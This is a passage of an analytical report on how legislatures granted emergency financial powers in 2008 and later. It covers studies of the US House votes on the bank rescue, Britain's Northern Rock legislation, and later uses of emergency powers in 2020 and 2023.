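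The published estimates can be used to compare two members who are alike in all but one respect. In the researchers' simpler model, which leaves out this difference in responsiveness, a Republican's chance of voting for HERA in July was

0.015 + 6.66 × default rate − 0.866 × ideology score + 0.028 × ln(contributions),

where "contributions" means the average amount, in dollars, that the member received from the financial industry in each two-year election cycle. The researchers fitted the same model to a vote on May 8, 2008, when the House approved the homeowner program that later became part of HERA, despite a veto threat from President Bush. The table applies both sets of estimates to members with the median Republican contributions of about $105,000. The high and low values are those that a tenth of Republicans lay above or below.

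| Republican member | Ideology score | District default rate | Chance of a yes, May 8 | Chance of a yes, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less conservative | 0.32 | 5.2% | 43% | 41% |
| More conservative | 0.77 | 5.2% | 0% | 2% |
| Median ideology, few defaults | 0.53 | 3.4% | 14% | 11% |
| Median ideology, many defaults | 0.53 | 7.7% | 29% | 39% |

(The May figure for the more conservative member comes out slightly below zero, which can happen in a straight-line model.)

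Ideology made a difference of about 40 points in both months. Defaults made a difference of 16 points in May and 29 in July, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the influence of defaults grew.

### Campaign money and the bank rescue

Mian and his colleagues found that, in the whole House, money from the financial industry had a clear effect on votes for EESA, the October bank rescue, but mortgage defaults did not. According to *Dems Voting Yes On Bailout Got 2x More From Banks*, a release by MAPLight, a group that tracks money in politics, members who voted yes on September 29 had received an unadjusted average of $231,877 from banks and securities firms over about five years, compared with $150,982 for those who voted no.

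Donors may give to members who already agree with them, so the raw difference may overstate the money's effect. Holding ideology and default rates constant, Mian and colleagues estimate that a member who had received about 2.6 times as much money as another was 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes on October 3. The estimate doubles when they also control for seniority, committee seats and the makeup of the district, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

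Conservatives again seemed to respond less, this time to industry contributions. Suppose one member received $23,300 per election cycle from the industry and another received $308,100, roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles among Democrats. By the published estimates, that difference raises the chance of a yes vote by about 31 points for a member with the average Democrat's ideology score. For a member with the average Republican's score, it lowers the chance by about 4 points, practically no effect. This result is less secure than the one for defaults. When the researchers let the effect of contributions vary with many other characteristics, ideology's estimated influence on that effect shrinks by more than half and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

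To test whether the money changed votes, Mian and his colleagues looked at members who were not running again and so no longer needed donations. (They count 24 such members in the text and 34 in a table.) Past contributions made no difference to how these members voted, which the researchers treat as a sign that donations influence members who want to be re-elected. But the reason could instead be that these members' support was already so high that contributions could hardly have raised it. The researchers' estimates imply that, at typical levels of contributions, retiring members were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes than other members. Since 61 percent of the House voted yes, nearly all the retiring members must have done so.

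*An Analysis of the Financial Services Bailout Vote* (Couch, Foster and colleagues, 2011) examined the September 29 vote without an ideology score, using only party, years in Congress, contributions and membership of the House Financial Services Committee. The table uses the study's estimates for members with 12 years in Congress who were not on the committee, and sets contributions at MAPLight's two averages.

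| Member | Contributions of $150,982 | Contributions of $231,877 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 37% | 47% |
| Democrat | 70% | 77% |

In this model, party matters far more than money. But Mian and his colleagues find that party makes no clear difference once they control for ideology, so the party effect here probably mostly reflects ideology.

Couch and colleagues also overstate how much they explain when they write that their four variables account for almost three-fourths of the variation in the House vote. They base this on a "percent concordant" of 72.2, which means that for a random pair of one yes voter and one no voter, the model gives the yes voter the higher chance of voting yes about 72 percent of the time. Guessing would get 50 percent. The main models of Mian and his colleagues explain about a tenth to a fifth of the variation in the EESA votes, so most of what decided individual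 votes remains unexplained.

### Members' own investments

Some members of Congress also had their own money at stake. In *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, Tahoun and van Lent (2019) used financial disclosure forms to identify 126 House members who owned shares in banks or life insurers in 2008. After controlling for ideology, district and donations, they estimate that these members had a 67 percent chance of voting yes on September 29, compared with 41 percent for other members. On October 3, the figures were 73 and 54 percent.

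The size of the gap depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets* (Tahoun and van Lent, 2016), reports that 58 percent of investors and 43 percent of other members actually voted yes on September 29, a gap of 15 points. Matching each investor with a similar member who owned no such shares gave a gap of 12 or 13 points. So the estimate of 26 points is probably too high.

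It is also unclear why members who owned bank shares voted for the rescue. They may have wanted to protect their money, or they may have both bought the shares and supported the rescue because they thought banks were important. They may also have understood the crisis better because they saw their own holdings fall. In 2016 the researchers concluded that self-interest was the more likely explanation, but by 2019 they accepted that their data could not distinguish between the three explanations.

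The paper's best evidence against the belief explanation comes from 56 members who had owned financial shares but sold them before 2008. These former investors presumably still thought banks were important, but their votes did not clearly differ from those of members who had never invested. Among 84 members whose spouses had certain retirement plans, those whose spouses' plans lost money in 2008 were also more likely to vote yes.

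Both results fit self-interest, but they fit the information explanation equally well, since a member who had sold the shares would not have seen the losses either. Pure self-interest is also less convincing because the median investor, with a net worth of $2.3 million, lost only about $4,500 on financial shares on September 29. Under either explanation, these members responded to losses, and their losses by the spring had been much smaller.

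### The fear of voters

Tahoun and van Lent find, like Mian and his colleagues, that members who were not seeking re-election were far more likely to support the rescue. By one of their estimates, a member with an otherwise even chance of voting yes on September 29 had a 94 percent chance if leaving. Only about 6 percent of House members were leaving, so the true figure could easily be below 80 percent, but the effect is still large.

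This is some of the best statistical support for Geithner's remark that a rational politician looks at a bank rescue and decides not to vote for it. Many members who voted no would probably have voted yes if they had not faced reelection. But members who chose to retire may already have differed from the rest, for example by being less attached to their party's positions.

Members were less likely to vote for the rescue when more of their voters opposed it. In a typical district, a little over 70 percent of people were opposed. If opposition was 10 points higher, a member with an even chance of voting yes became about 40 percent likely to do so. These opinions come from a survey conducted after the votes, by which time members could have influenced their voters' views. Using a less detailed survey from September instead did not change the results for investors.

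### Who switched?

Fifty-eight members switched from no to yes between September 29 and October 3, and one switched from yes to no. Mian and his colleagues compared the 58 with the other members who had voted no the first time. Members were more likely to switch if they were less conservative or had more constituents working in finance. About 5 percent of workers in a typical district had jobs in the industry, and each additional percentage point made a switch almost 6 percentage points more likely. Campaign contributions had no clear effect.

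The factors that predicted whether members switched their votes differed somewhat by party. Democrats were more likely to switch if their districts had many mortgage defaults or many households with incomes above $200,000. For Republicans, the share of constituents working in finance mattered most.

These results fit the idea that the market fall changed members' minds, since people with high incomes or jobs in finance had the most to lose from it. The share of financial workers had not clearly affected the September 29 vote, but it did affect the vote on October 3. This is better evidence than the link with high incomes, because many high-income households also stood to gain from the tax relief that the Senate had added to the bill.

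In *The $700 Billion Bailout*, Ramírez, an economist at the FDIC's research center, gives more credit to the additions. Ramírez finds that switching was linked to donations from the American Bankers Association, which mostly represents small and medium-sized banks and had lobbied for higher deposit insurance. The link was strongest for members with little power in Congress, as measured by a commercial rating of each member's ability to advance an agenda. Ramírez suggests that lobbyists first approached the members who were easiest to persuade, and concludes that the rescue would "in all probability" have failed again without the bankers' pressure.

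That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The bill passed by 92 votes, so it would have failed only if at least 46 yes votes had been no votes. The bankers would therefore have had to win over most of the 58 switchers. His model is also hardly any better at identifying switchers than guessing that nobody switched, which would be right for about 87 percent of members.

Another problem is that Ramírez compares the switchers with everyone else in the House, including the 204 members who voted yes both times and had no reason to switch. He finds that powerful members were less likely to switch, but they were also more likely to have voted yes in the first place. Mian and his colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at members who voted no the first time. But they did not test the bankers' association separately, so its donations may still have mattered to some members.

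No study isolates the effect of the tax breaks or the other additions. Party leaders also pressed members hard before the second vote and presumably concentrated on those they thought they could persuade, so the characteristics of the switchers may partly reflect whom the leaders chose to press. Tahoun and van Lent consider the September 29 vote a better test of members' own preferences for this reason.

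### Did ideology matter?

Ramírez says that ideology played a limited role in both EESA votes, while Mian and his colleagues find that it was one of the strongest influences, but their results differ less than these conclusions suggest. Ramírez finds that conservative members were less likely to vote yes on October 3 and less likely to switch. He finds no clear effect only for September 29, where he includes both ideology and party. The two are so closely related that he cannot separate their effects, and he notes that dropping either one makes the other statistically significant.

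The studies also measure local conditions differently. Ramírez reports that two days after the October vote, the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor found no effect of economic conditions, but some of their data covered whole states. A state can contain both badly damaged and prosperous districts, so state averages can hide an effect. Ramírez used figures for smaller areas and found that unemployment and foreclosures affected weaker and more powerful members differently. He argues that the bill failed on September 29 because too few districts had suffered enough. This would support the officials' case, but neither measure had a clear effect across the whole House.

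### What would have been different in spring 2008?

Congress did not vote on bank rescue powers in the spring, so the table extrapolates from votes that members took under stress and is a rough guide.

| Influence | In spring 2008 | Likely effect on a bank rescue vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Practically the same, since members' scores hardly change from one Congress to the next | As strong as in September |
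| Financial industry contributions | Mostly already given | Similar, if the industry had wanted the bill |
| Mortgage defaults | Already high by the end of 2007 | Small, unless the bill also helped homeowners |
| Constituents' market losses | Much smaller | Much weaker support |
| Members' own losses | Much smaller | Weaker support |
| Fear of voters | Election about six months away instead of five weeks | Perhaps a little less opposition |

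The studies support the officials on this point, since they suggest that the plan the House rejected in September would have received fewer than 205 votes in May. The influences that favored a yes vote would have been the same or weaker, and the election being further away would probably not have made up for that.

It is less certain whether a different plan could have passed. Mortgage defaults were already influencing Republican votes on May 8, four months before Lehman failed, so members did respond to harm before a crash when it affected their own voters. The danger on Wall Street seems to have mattered less to Republicans that summer. Between the May and July votes, shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collapsed and Bush withdrew his veto threat, but the number of Republicans voting yes rose only from 39 to 45. But the bill had also changed, and some Republicans who had supported help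 for homeowners may have disliked rescuing the two companies.

All 229 Democrats who voted on May 8 supported the homeowner program, which was enough for a House majority without any Republican votes. If officials had added capital for banks to that bill, the result in the House would have depended mostly on how many of those Democrats still supported it. The studies cannot show how many would have, because nearly all Democrats voted the same way whenever a bill included housing aid.

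## Did Britain obtain its powers before the panic?

The British government had a majority in the House of Commons throughout the crisis, so it had little reason to fear that lawmakers would refuse it a rescue power. If it also waited for a bank to fail before asking for one, Congress's reluctance cannot fully explain why American officials waited.

In September 2007, savers rushed to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender. Britain then had no special regime for failing banks, so an insolvent bank would have gone through the same procedure as any other company.

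That procedure would have locked savers out of their accounts for months. The British Treasury and its advisers thought it could also cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion, according to *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (National Audit Office 2009), a report by Britain's public spending auditor. Instead, the Treasury guaranteed the bank's deposits and later much of its other borrowing, up to £51 billion in all. It also told a team of officials to draft a nationalization law as a precaution.

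Ministers hoped not to need the draft. They thought a private buyer might come forward, and that nationalizing a bank could damage Britain's reputation as a financial center. The search took five months and ended with two detailed bids. The Treasury estimated that accepting one of them would mean a subsidy of £1.9 billion to £2.2 billion, compared with £1.3 billion for public ownership. European Union rules also required a long-term plan for the bank by March 2008, so in February ministers gave up on a sale and went to Parliament.

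### Three days in February

Parliament passed the Banking (Special Provisions) Act in three days. The Commons dealt with every stage on February 19, 2008, and approved the bill by 293 votes to 167, according to BBC News' *Northern Rock bill clears Commons* (2008). The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, debated it on February 20 and 21, and it became law on the evening of February 21. The Treasury took over Northern Rock the next day.

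According to HM Treasury's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* (2008), the Act allowed the Treasury to sign an order transferring a bank's shares, or all or part of its business, to the state or to a private company without the shareholders' consent. It could do this only to counter a serious threat to the financial system, or to protect the public interest in a bank it had already supported. The power to begin such transfers expired after one year.

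An independent valuer would decide how much to pay the shareholders, assuming that all public support had been withdrawn. Alistair Darling, the chancellor of the exchequer (Britain's finance minister), argued that Northern Rock would have gone bankrupt without that support, so taxpayers should not have to pay for value they had created.

The Act covered every British bank and building society (a lender owned by its members), largely because of parliamentary procedure. A bill that singles out one company's private interests becomes a "hybrid" bill, which the people affected can petition against and contest before a committee. Darling told the Commons that this could take years, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. The Treasury therefore wrote a general law, although Darling said he had "no intention at present" of using it on any bank other than Northern Rock. A minister in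 the Lords was more open about its other possible uses, saying that the powers gave "additional scope for action, if it is needed", according to Hansard's *Banking (Special Provisions) Bill* (2008).

### What Parliament objected to

Members complained most about the timetable. Simon Hughes, a Liberal Democrat, supported the bill and said it had been his party's idea, but wanted the Commons to take a second day over it. Another member pointed out that the government had taken five months to decide and was giving the House about five and a half hours. In evidence to the House of Lords Constitution Committee (2009), the law professor Anthony Bradley later asked why a 24-page bill could not have come back the following day. He attributed the speed to the government's own decision to act and saw no outside emergency that required it. The government replied that prolonged doubt over who owned the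 bank could have started another run.

The Conservatives, the main opposition party, called the bill a "huge blank cheque," a complaint that American senators would make about Paulson's request five months later. Their opening speaker said that members did not know what the bank would cost, how many of its loans were bad or how long the state would own it (Hansard, 2008). Hedge funds might demand £4 a share in court, almost £2 billion in total. By the speaker's figures, nationalization would also raise taxpayers' exposure from £55 billion to £110 billion.

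The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, a Lords committee that checks how much lawmaking power bills give ministers, objected in its *Fifth Report* that a transfer order would take effect before either chamber had voted on it. Parliament could annul the order within 40 days, but that would not return the bank to its shareholders. The committee wanted a vote first. In a memorandum on the bill, HM Treasury answered that it might have only days to act, possibly while Parliament was away, and that markets would not trust a transfer that still needed approval.

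The government partly gave way. The final Act required Parliament to approve orders on compensation and on building society law, but transfers still took effect at once. The committee accepted such broad powers only because the bill's limits, including the one-year expiry, meant it had to consider only how the current government would use them. Peers also voted against exempting Northern Rock from freedom of information law, as Taxation (2008) reported.

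Few of these objections were to a takeover power itself. The Conservatives opposed nationalization, but they wanted the Bank of England to take charge of failing banks and reorganize them. Darling told them the clauses on transferring shares and business contained the sort of power they were asking for.

### Bradford & Bingley and the Icelandic banks

At 7:40 a.m. on September 29, 2008, hours before the House of Representatives rejected the American rescue bill, the British Treasury made an order taking over Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender. The order came into force at 8:00, and Parliament received it at 11:00. Abbey National took the savings accounts and branches after winning an auction, and the state kept the rest, according to the Bank of England's *Bradford & Bingley plc Statement by the Chancellor* (2008).

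Parliament was in recess that morning, as the Treasury had warned it might be. The Lords committee's proposal might not have prevented the takeover, because the committee had suggested an exception for long recesses.

The *Bradford & Bingley plc Transfer of Securities and Property etc. Order 2008* also prevented parties to the bank's contracts from using the takeover as grounds to end them, demand early repayment or call for more collateral. American officials had failed to solve this problem two weeks earlier, when Lehman's trading partners were free to cancel their contracts. The British order also changed the terms of £850 million of the bank's lower-ranking debt so that failing to repay the principal on time would not count as a default.

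The National Audit Office called the availability of these powers "crucial" to the Treasury's ability to act quickly. The Treasury had guaranteed Northern Rock for five months without controlling it, but it could take control of Bradford & Bingley before committing large sums. Experience also helped, because officials had already worked through the options once and had been watching Bradford & Bingley before it got into trouble.

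The Treasury used the Act again in early October, when Iceland's banks collapsed. WordDisk's *Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008* records its use on October 8 for Heritable, the British subsidiary of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki. The Treasury also used it for another Icelandic bank's subsidiary, Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander, and moved both subsidiaries' savers to the Dutch bank ING. But the Act applied only to institutions formed under British law, so it did not cover the branch through which Landsbanki itself took British savings online.

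### Buying shares in the big banks

A power to take over one failing bank could not deal with a shortage of capital at several of the largest. On October 13, 2008, a day before the US Treasury announced its own program, the British government announced how much it would invest in its biggest troubled banks. It bought £37 billion of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland and the banks that became Lloyds Banking Group, and in November 2009 agreed to buy up to £39 billion more, according to Phillips (2009), citing a later National Audit Office review. The British Treasury also promised to cover any losses the Bank of England made on more than £200 billion of emergency lending.

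The February Act does not seem to have been the legal basis for these purchases. The banks agreed to sell new shares, so the Treasury did not need to force a sale. The Act's spending clause covered banks that the Treasury had taken over, and it had not taken over these. The Treasury most likely relied on the government's ordinary freedom to make contracts, using money voted by Parliament.

This freedom allowed the Treasury to guarantee billions of pounds of Northern Rock deposits in September 2007 with no specific law behind it. British practice was to tell Parliament about such a commitment as early as possible and to consider asking for legal cover. Parliament provided that cover five months later, in a clause that applied to promises made both before and after the Act. In the United States, the Anti-Deficiency Act meant that Paulson needed a vote in Congress before he could make such a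 commitment.

### The permanent law

The permanent law took much longer than the emergency one. The authorities published a discussion paper in October 2007, a month after the run, and consulted again in January and July 2008. The government introduced the Banking Bill on October 7, 2008, during the panic. HM Treasury acknowledged in its *Banking Bill explanatory note* (2008) that Britain still had no permanent regime for failing banks. According to the law firm CMS's *The Banking Act 2009* (2009), Parliament passed the Act on February 12, 2009, and its main provisions came into force on February 21, just as the temporary powers ran out.

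The Act gave the authorities three main tools for a bank that was failing or likely to fail:

- they could sell all or part of it to a private buyer without the shareholders' consent;
- they could move all or part of its business to a bridge bank owned by the Bank of England until they found a buyer;
- the Treasury could take the whole bank into temporary public ownership.

The Act also created special insolvency procedures for banks. One is designed to pay insured savers quickly or move their accounts to another bank. Another keeps the leftover part of a divided bank running while the buyer or bridge bank needs its services, such as computer systems.

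### An early failure or a parliamentary majority?

Britain had a different system of government from the United States, and its bank run came earlier. The table shows which powers each country obtained and when.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First run on a major firm | Northern Rock, September 2007 | Bear Stearns, March 2008 |
| First new takeover power | February 2008, over banks and building societies | July 2008, over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
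| Time from request to law | Three days after the bill's introduction | Seventeen days after Paulson's announcement |
| Government capital for the largest banks | October 2008 | October 2008 |
| Permanent regime for failing banks | February 2009 | In place for decades |
| Permanent regime for other large financial firms | Not part of the 2008 Act | July 2010 |

The run on Northern Rock best explains why Britain had a takeover power before the panic. The governing party had held a Commons majority since 1997, and crisis exercises from 2004 onward had shown officials that they did not know how to handle a major bank's failure. The Treasury did some preliminary work but did not consider the problem a priority while the economy was healthy. Edward Leigh, who chaired the Commons committee that examines public spending, said in UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock*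 (2009) that "nothing much was done." The Treasury had not asked Parliament for a takeover power before the run.

The Treasury started work on a consultation paper early in 2007, months before the run, so Britain would probably have reformed its law eventually. But the Treasury had no draft law when it needed one. British officials had prepared better in the past. In 1969 the home secretary ordered draft emergency laws for Northern Ireland, and a former senior official told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that this work proved very important when a bill was needed in 1973.

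The government's majority mostly explains the speed. British governments often rush bills through, and the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists many since 1974 that passed the Commons in a single day. In 1972 a court ruled around midday that the army in Northern Ireland lacked certain powers of arrest and search, and by three o'clock the attorney general was promising a new law that day. An American president cannot promise a law the same day, even with a friendly Congress.

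Still, the February Act might have passed even if the government had lacked a Commons majority. The Liberal Democrats supported it in principle, and the Conservatives wanted a different kind of takeover power. The government had no majority in the Lords, where the Conservatives hoped to defeat it on some points with Liberal Democrat help, yet the bill passed in two days. This is only limited evidence, because peers usually give way to the elected chamber. A weaker government would probably have had to accept more debate and a narrower law.

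A majority also did not make ministers act early. They waited five months to nationalize Northern Rock, although their officials had started drafting the law in the first weeks. In 2012 the same spending committee concluded that this was too long (Johnstone, 2012, *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC*). Ministers had their own reasons to wait, including the hope of a sale and a dislike of nationalization that Paulson shared, so they could delay as American officials did even without a Congress that might block them.

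The difference between Britain and the United States was also smaller than it first appears. The power Britain gained in February 2008 resembled what the FDIC already had over American banks, and the British Treasury's notes on the Act cite the United States as a country with bridge banks. The Act also excluded firms, such as brokers, that took deposits only as part of another business. It therefore probably gave the Treasury no power over Lehman's London securities firm, which went into ordinary administration on September 15. Both countries still lacked a way to wind down an investment bank.

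The timing of the capital injections is a more useful comparison for a rescue of the whole banking system. The British government, like the American one, bought no shares in its largest banks until October 2008, even though Britain had seen a bank run a year before the panic. Fear of a hostile legislature cannot explain the British delay, because ministers could count on the Commons. They may have thought the big banks could still raise money privately, or not known how much the banks needed.

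## Should emergency powers stand ready, or be granted in the crisis?

Britain could take over Bradford & Bingley in a morning because Parliament had passed the necessary law seven months earlier. American officials had no such law for putting capital into banks, and waited fifteen days for one during the worst weeks of the crisis. Standing authority, meaning emergency powers made law before a crisis, lets officials act at once, without having to frighten the public to win votes or risk a lost vote that could worsen the panic.

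The drawbacks of standing powers are moral hazard and weak consent, since officials can commit huge sums to unpopular firms without a vote by elected representatives. When Congress grants a power during the crisis, members know roughly what they are approving and can fit it to the event. But the power comes late, and Congress may refuse to grant it.

### Weighing speed against risk-taking

Gordon and Muller, who propose a standby rescue fund, add that officials who need votes in mid-crisis may ask for too little, as Paulson did when he requested only asset purchases. They also have some evidence that the officials' warnings hurt the economy. In Gallup's daily poll, the share of Americans worried about their own finances rose from about 35% to about 45% around the time of the September 2008 debate, although Lehman's failure must have caused some of that increase.

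Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a severe crisis costs 10 percent of a year's national income if officials must wait for Congress, and 6 percent if they can act at once. Standing powers are then worth having unless they encourage so much risk-taking that such crises become more than two-thirds more frequent (10 / 6 is about 1.67).

Gordon and Muller doubt that firms took more risk before 2008 because of Section 13(3), which the Fed had not used for such loans in 70 years. They are probably right, since lenders could hardly count on a clause that few of them remembered, but after the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG, lenders had reason to remember it.

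Later evidence is mixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015) describes a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The GAO found signs that large banks could borrow more cheaply than smaller ones during the crisis, which would fit with lenders expecting the government to rescue large banks. For 2012 and 2013, more versions of its model showed large banks paying higher rates than smaller ones than showed them paying lower rates. New limits on rescues may have made lenders more careful, but stricter capital rules and the recovery could also explain the change.

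### The banking law of 1991

In the 1980s, hundreds of savings and loan associations (lenders that specialized in mortgages) and a record number of banks went bankrupt. By 1991 the failures had exhausted the FDIC's bank insurance fund, and Congress had to find money for it. The first Senate version of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act appeared on March 5, and President George H. W. Bush signed the act on December 19.

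Members of Congress mostly wanted to restrict rescues. Todd (1992), in *FDICIA's Discount Window Provisions*, reports that the House Banking Committee studied about 500 banks that received extended loans from the Fed between 1985 and 1990, and that roughly 90 percent of them failed. While the Fed lent, depositors with more than the insured amount could withdraw all their money, and the Fed held the best assets as collateral. When a bank failed, the FDIC had to cover the remaining depositors out of what was left.

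The new law therefore limited most Fed loans to undercapitalized banks to 60 days in any 120. It also created the least-cost rule for failing banks, which usually meant losses for uninsured depositors. The FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury secretary must all approve any use of the law's systemic risk exception to that rule. Other banks would pay for any loss under the exception through a special charge.

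The exception looks like a grant of emergency power, but regulators had already been rescuing uninsured depositors on their own judgment, most famously at Continental Illinois in 1984. Congress made them follow a procedure and report to it. The change seems to have had some effect. Gordon and Muller write that uninsured depositors' losses averaged about 12 percent in the failures of 1986 to 1991 and 65 percent in those of 1992 to 1994. (An average loss of 65 percent would be extraordinarily high, so these may really be the shares of failures in which uninsured depositors lost anything.)

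The same law also expanded Section 13(3). When the stock market crashed in October 1987, several Wall Street firms came close to failing, and the Fed could help them only by lending to banks that then lent to the firms. A government task force recommended reforms, but Litan, in a history of financial policy in the 1980s, notes that Congress did not act on them. Senator Christopher Dodd, who wanted the Fed to be able to lend to securities firms in another such crash, got a smaller change into the 1991 law. Borrowers no longer had to offer the kinds of collateral that banks used at the Fed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a 2020 report on emergency lending.

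*FDICIA's emergency liquidity provisions* (1993), published by the Cleveland Fed, pointed out that a law meant to shrink the safety net for weak banks had extended it to uninsured firms, whatever their capital. Much of the collateral the Fed accepted from Bear Stearns, AIG and the securities dealers in 2008 would probably not have qualified under the wording that law replaced. Congress had formally consented to this change, but most voters, and probably many members, did not know it had.

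### What Congress gave and took away in 2010

In July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, the Dodd-Frank Act gave the government the resolution authority that Paulson, Bernanke and Bair had wanted in the summer of 2008. Using it on a large financial firm requires approvals much like those for the 1991 exception. Two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board (or of the SEC, for a securities firm) must approve, as must the Treasury secretary after consulting the president.

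The FDIC can then take over the parent company while its subsidiaries go on trading. Holders of the parent's long-term debt absorb the losses, and trading partners must wait briefly before they can cancel their contracts. The government can provide cash for the process, but the financial industry pays any final cost. Geithner calls the design elegant and very promising for the failure of a single large firm. Like Gordon and Muller, he doubts it would work when many firms are close to failing at once.

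Congress also narrowed the powers officials had used in 2008. The Fed may now lend under Section 13(3) only through programs open to a broad group of borrowers, and only with the Treasury secretary's approval. A 2015 Fed rule defines "broad" as at least five eligible borrowers and forbids loans that help a firm avoid bankruptcy. The FDIC can use the 1991 exception only for a bank that has already failed, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

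| Step | In 2008 | Since 2010, without a new vote in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Fed loan to one firm, such as AIG | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Fed loans to all the main securities dealers | Allowed | Allowed, if the Treasury secretary approves |
| FDIC guarantee of healthy banks' new debt | Allowed in a severe crisis | Not allowed |
| Treasury guarantee of money market funds | Allowed | Not allowed |
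| Government purchase of bank shares | Not allowed before EESA | Not allowed |
| Orderly takeover of an investment bank | Not allowed | Allowed |

The share purchases matter most for the question of an earlier rescue. The government ended the crisis by putting capital into banks, but Congress did not give officials a standing power to do so again. A Treasury secretary who foresaw another capital shortage would have to ask Congress, as Paulson did.

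### March 2020

Stocks began to fall in the second half of February 2020 as the coronavirus pandemic reached the United States, and by mid-March companies were struggling to borrow. Between March 17 and March 23, the Fed announced six lending programs under the narrowed Section 13(3). Four were closely modeled on programs from 2008, which must have saved time. The other two bought corporate bonds, which the Fed had not done in 2008.

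The Fed still had no power to buy corporate bonds directly, so it set up a company and lent it the money to buy them, much as it had done with Bear Stearns's mortgage assets. The Treasury promised $50 billion to absorb losses on five of the six programs. The money would come from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which was created in 1934 and had been used for money market funds in 2008. This made the Fed's loans safer, but the government as a whole bore the same risk.

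Congress then added far more money through the CARES Act, which passed the Senate by 96 votes to 0 on March 25 and became law two days later, about five weeks after the market peak. It provided up to $454 billion to support Fed lending to businesses, states and cities, according to the GAO. If the Treasury had used all of this to cover losses of up to 10 percent of the amount lent (a figure chosen only for illustration), it could have supported about $4.5 trillion of loans. The law also temporarily restored two powers that officials had lost since 2008, letting the FDIC guarantee bank debt and the Treasury guarantee money market funds.

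This is the best example of a legislature acting quickly in a crisis, and it counts against the fear that Congress will always hesitate. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. Nobody blamed companies for the virus, the bill sent money to households as well as businesses, and members could see shops and schools closing in their own districts. The example does fit the officials' argument in one respect, because Congress acted after the harm was visible.

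The consent also ran out quickly. The Fed programs backed by the CARES Act expired at the end of 2020, according to Labonte (2021) of the Congressional Research Service. Although the pandemic was worsening that winter and members debated an extension, Congress barred the Fed from reopening its programs for corporate bonds, municipal debt and medium-sized businesses.

### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, failed on Friday, March 10, 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Most of its deposits were far above the insured limit of $250,000. Signature Bank in New York failed that Sunday. If the FDIC had followed the least-cost rule, uninsured depositors would have taken losses, and depositors at similar banks might have run on Monday morning.

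Officials used the 1991 exception to protect all depositors. Letters from the FDIC (2023) and the Federal Reserve (2023), both dated March 12, show that the two boards unanimously supported using it for Silicon Valley Bank. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting President Joe Biden, and the agencies announced the decision that day, two days after the first failure. The Fed also opened a lending program for banks under Section 13(3). It had lent about $74 billion through the program by April 19, according to the GAO.

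The GAO later found that withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures and stabilized the following week. Its auditors think the guarantee probably helped, but they can't say what would have happened without it. First Republic, another large California bank, still failed on May 1.

The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). It recovered the money by charging other banks, as the 1991 law required. But a company treasurer who had kept tens of millions of dollars in one badly run bank lost nothing, and others may now expect the same treatment. Congress had limited deposit insurance, but two boards and a cabinet secretary waived the limit for these two banks in a weekend, using a procedure that Congress had also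 written.

### Do powers won after one disaster serve in the next?

| Case | Power | Who had to approve it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking law, 1991 | Wider Fed lending; the exception for systemically important banks | Congress and the president | Nine and a half months from the first Senate bill |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Resolution authority, with new limits on other powers | Congress and the president | 22 months from Lehman's failure |
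| Fed lending programs, 2020 | Section 13(3) | The Fed's board and the Treasury secretary | Days |
| CARES Act, 2020 | Up to $454 billion behind Fed lending | Congress and the president | About five weeks from the market peak |
| Uninsured depositors, 2023 | The 1991 exception | Two-thirds of two boards, and the Treasury secretary after consulting the president | Two days |

Several powers do fit the pattern of being ready because an earlier generation had suffered from lacking them, or from having them in a looser form. Congress passed Section 13(3) in 1932, after thousands of bank failures, and the Fed relied on it in 2008, 2020 and 2023. Congress also created the Exchange Stabilization Fund during the same depression. It added the systemic risk exception in 1991 in response to the failures of the 1980s, and regulators used that exception in 2008 and 2023.

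The powers were also used for purposes Congress had not intended. Congress meant Section 13(3) for ordinary businesses that could not borrow, but the Fed used it for Wall Street. A summary of the 2026 research report by Legis1 counts six uses of the 1991 exception and criticizes officials for using a tool for failing banks to support healthy ones. Broad wording made these laws useful decades later, but it also meant that the members who voted for them could not have known what uses they were approving.

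But disasters do not reliably produce new powers. Congress ignored the reform proposals that followed the 1987 crash until Dodd attached one to a bill prompted by a different crisis. After 2008 it added one major power and cut back several others, and in December 2020 it closed programs it had funded that March. Voters were angry after 2008 mostly because they thought officials had stopped the crisis by helping the wrong people, and less because officials had been unable to prevent it. That may be why members of Congress were readier to let the FDIC close a firm than to let the Treasury invest in one.

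The resolution authority created in 2010 has not yet been shown to work. Nobody had used it by 2015, and the firms that failed in 2023 were banks, which the FDIC could close under older law. With so few cases, it is also easy to remember only the powers that turned out to be useful.

Even so, the 1991 law complicates the officials' argument about 2008. Congress widened the Fed's lending powers in a year without a panic on Wall Street, in response to a crash four years earlier that had done little lasting harm. Members could therefore grant a power well before officials needed it. But that power cost no money at the time, was hard to understand, and was part of a bill that had to pass, while a $500 billion fund for banks had none of those advantages.

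### Did the limits of 2010 go too far?

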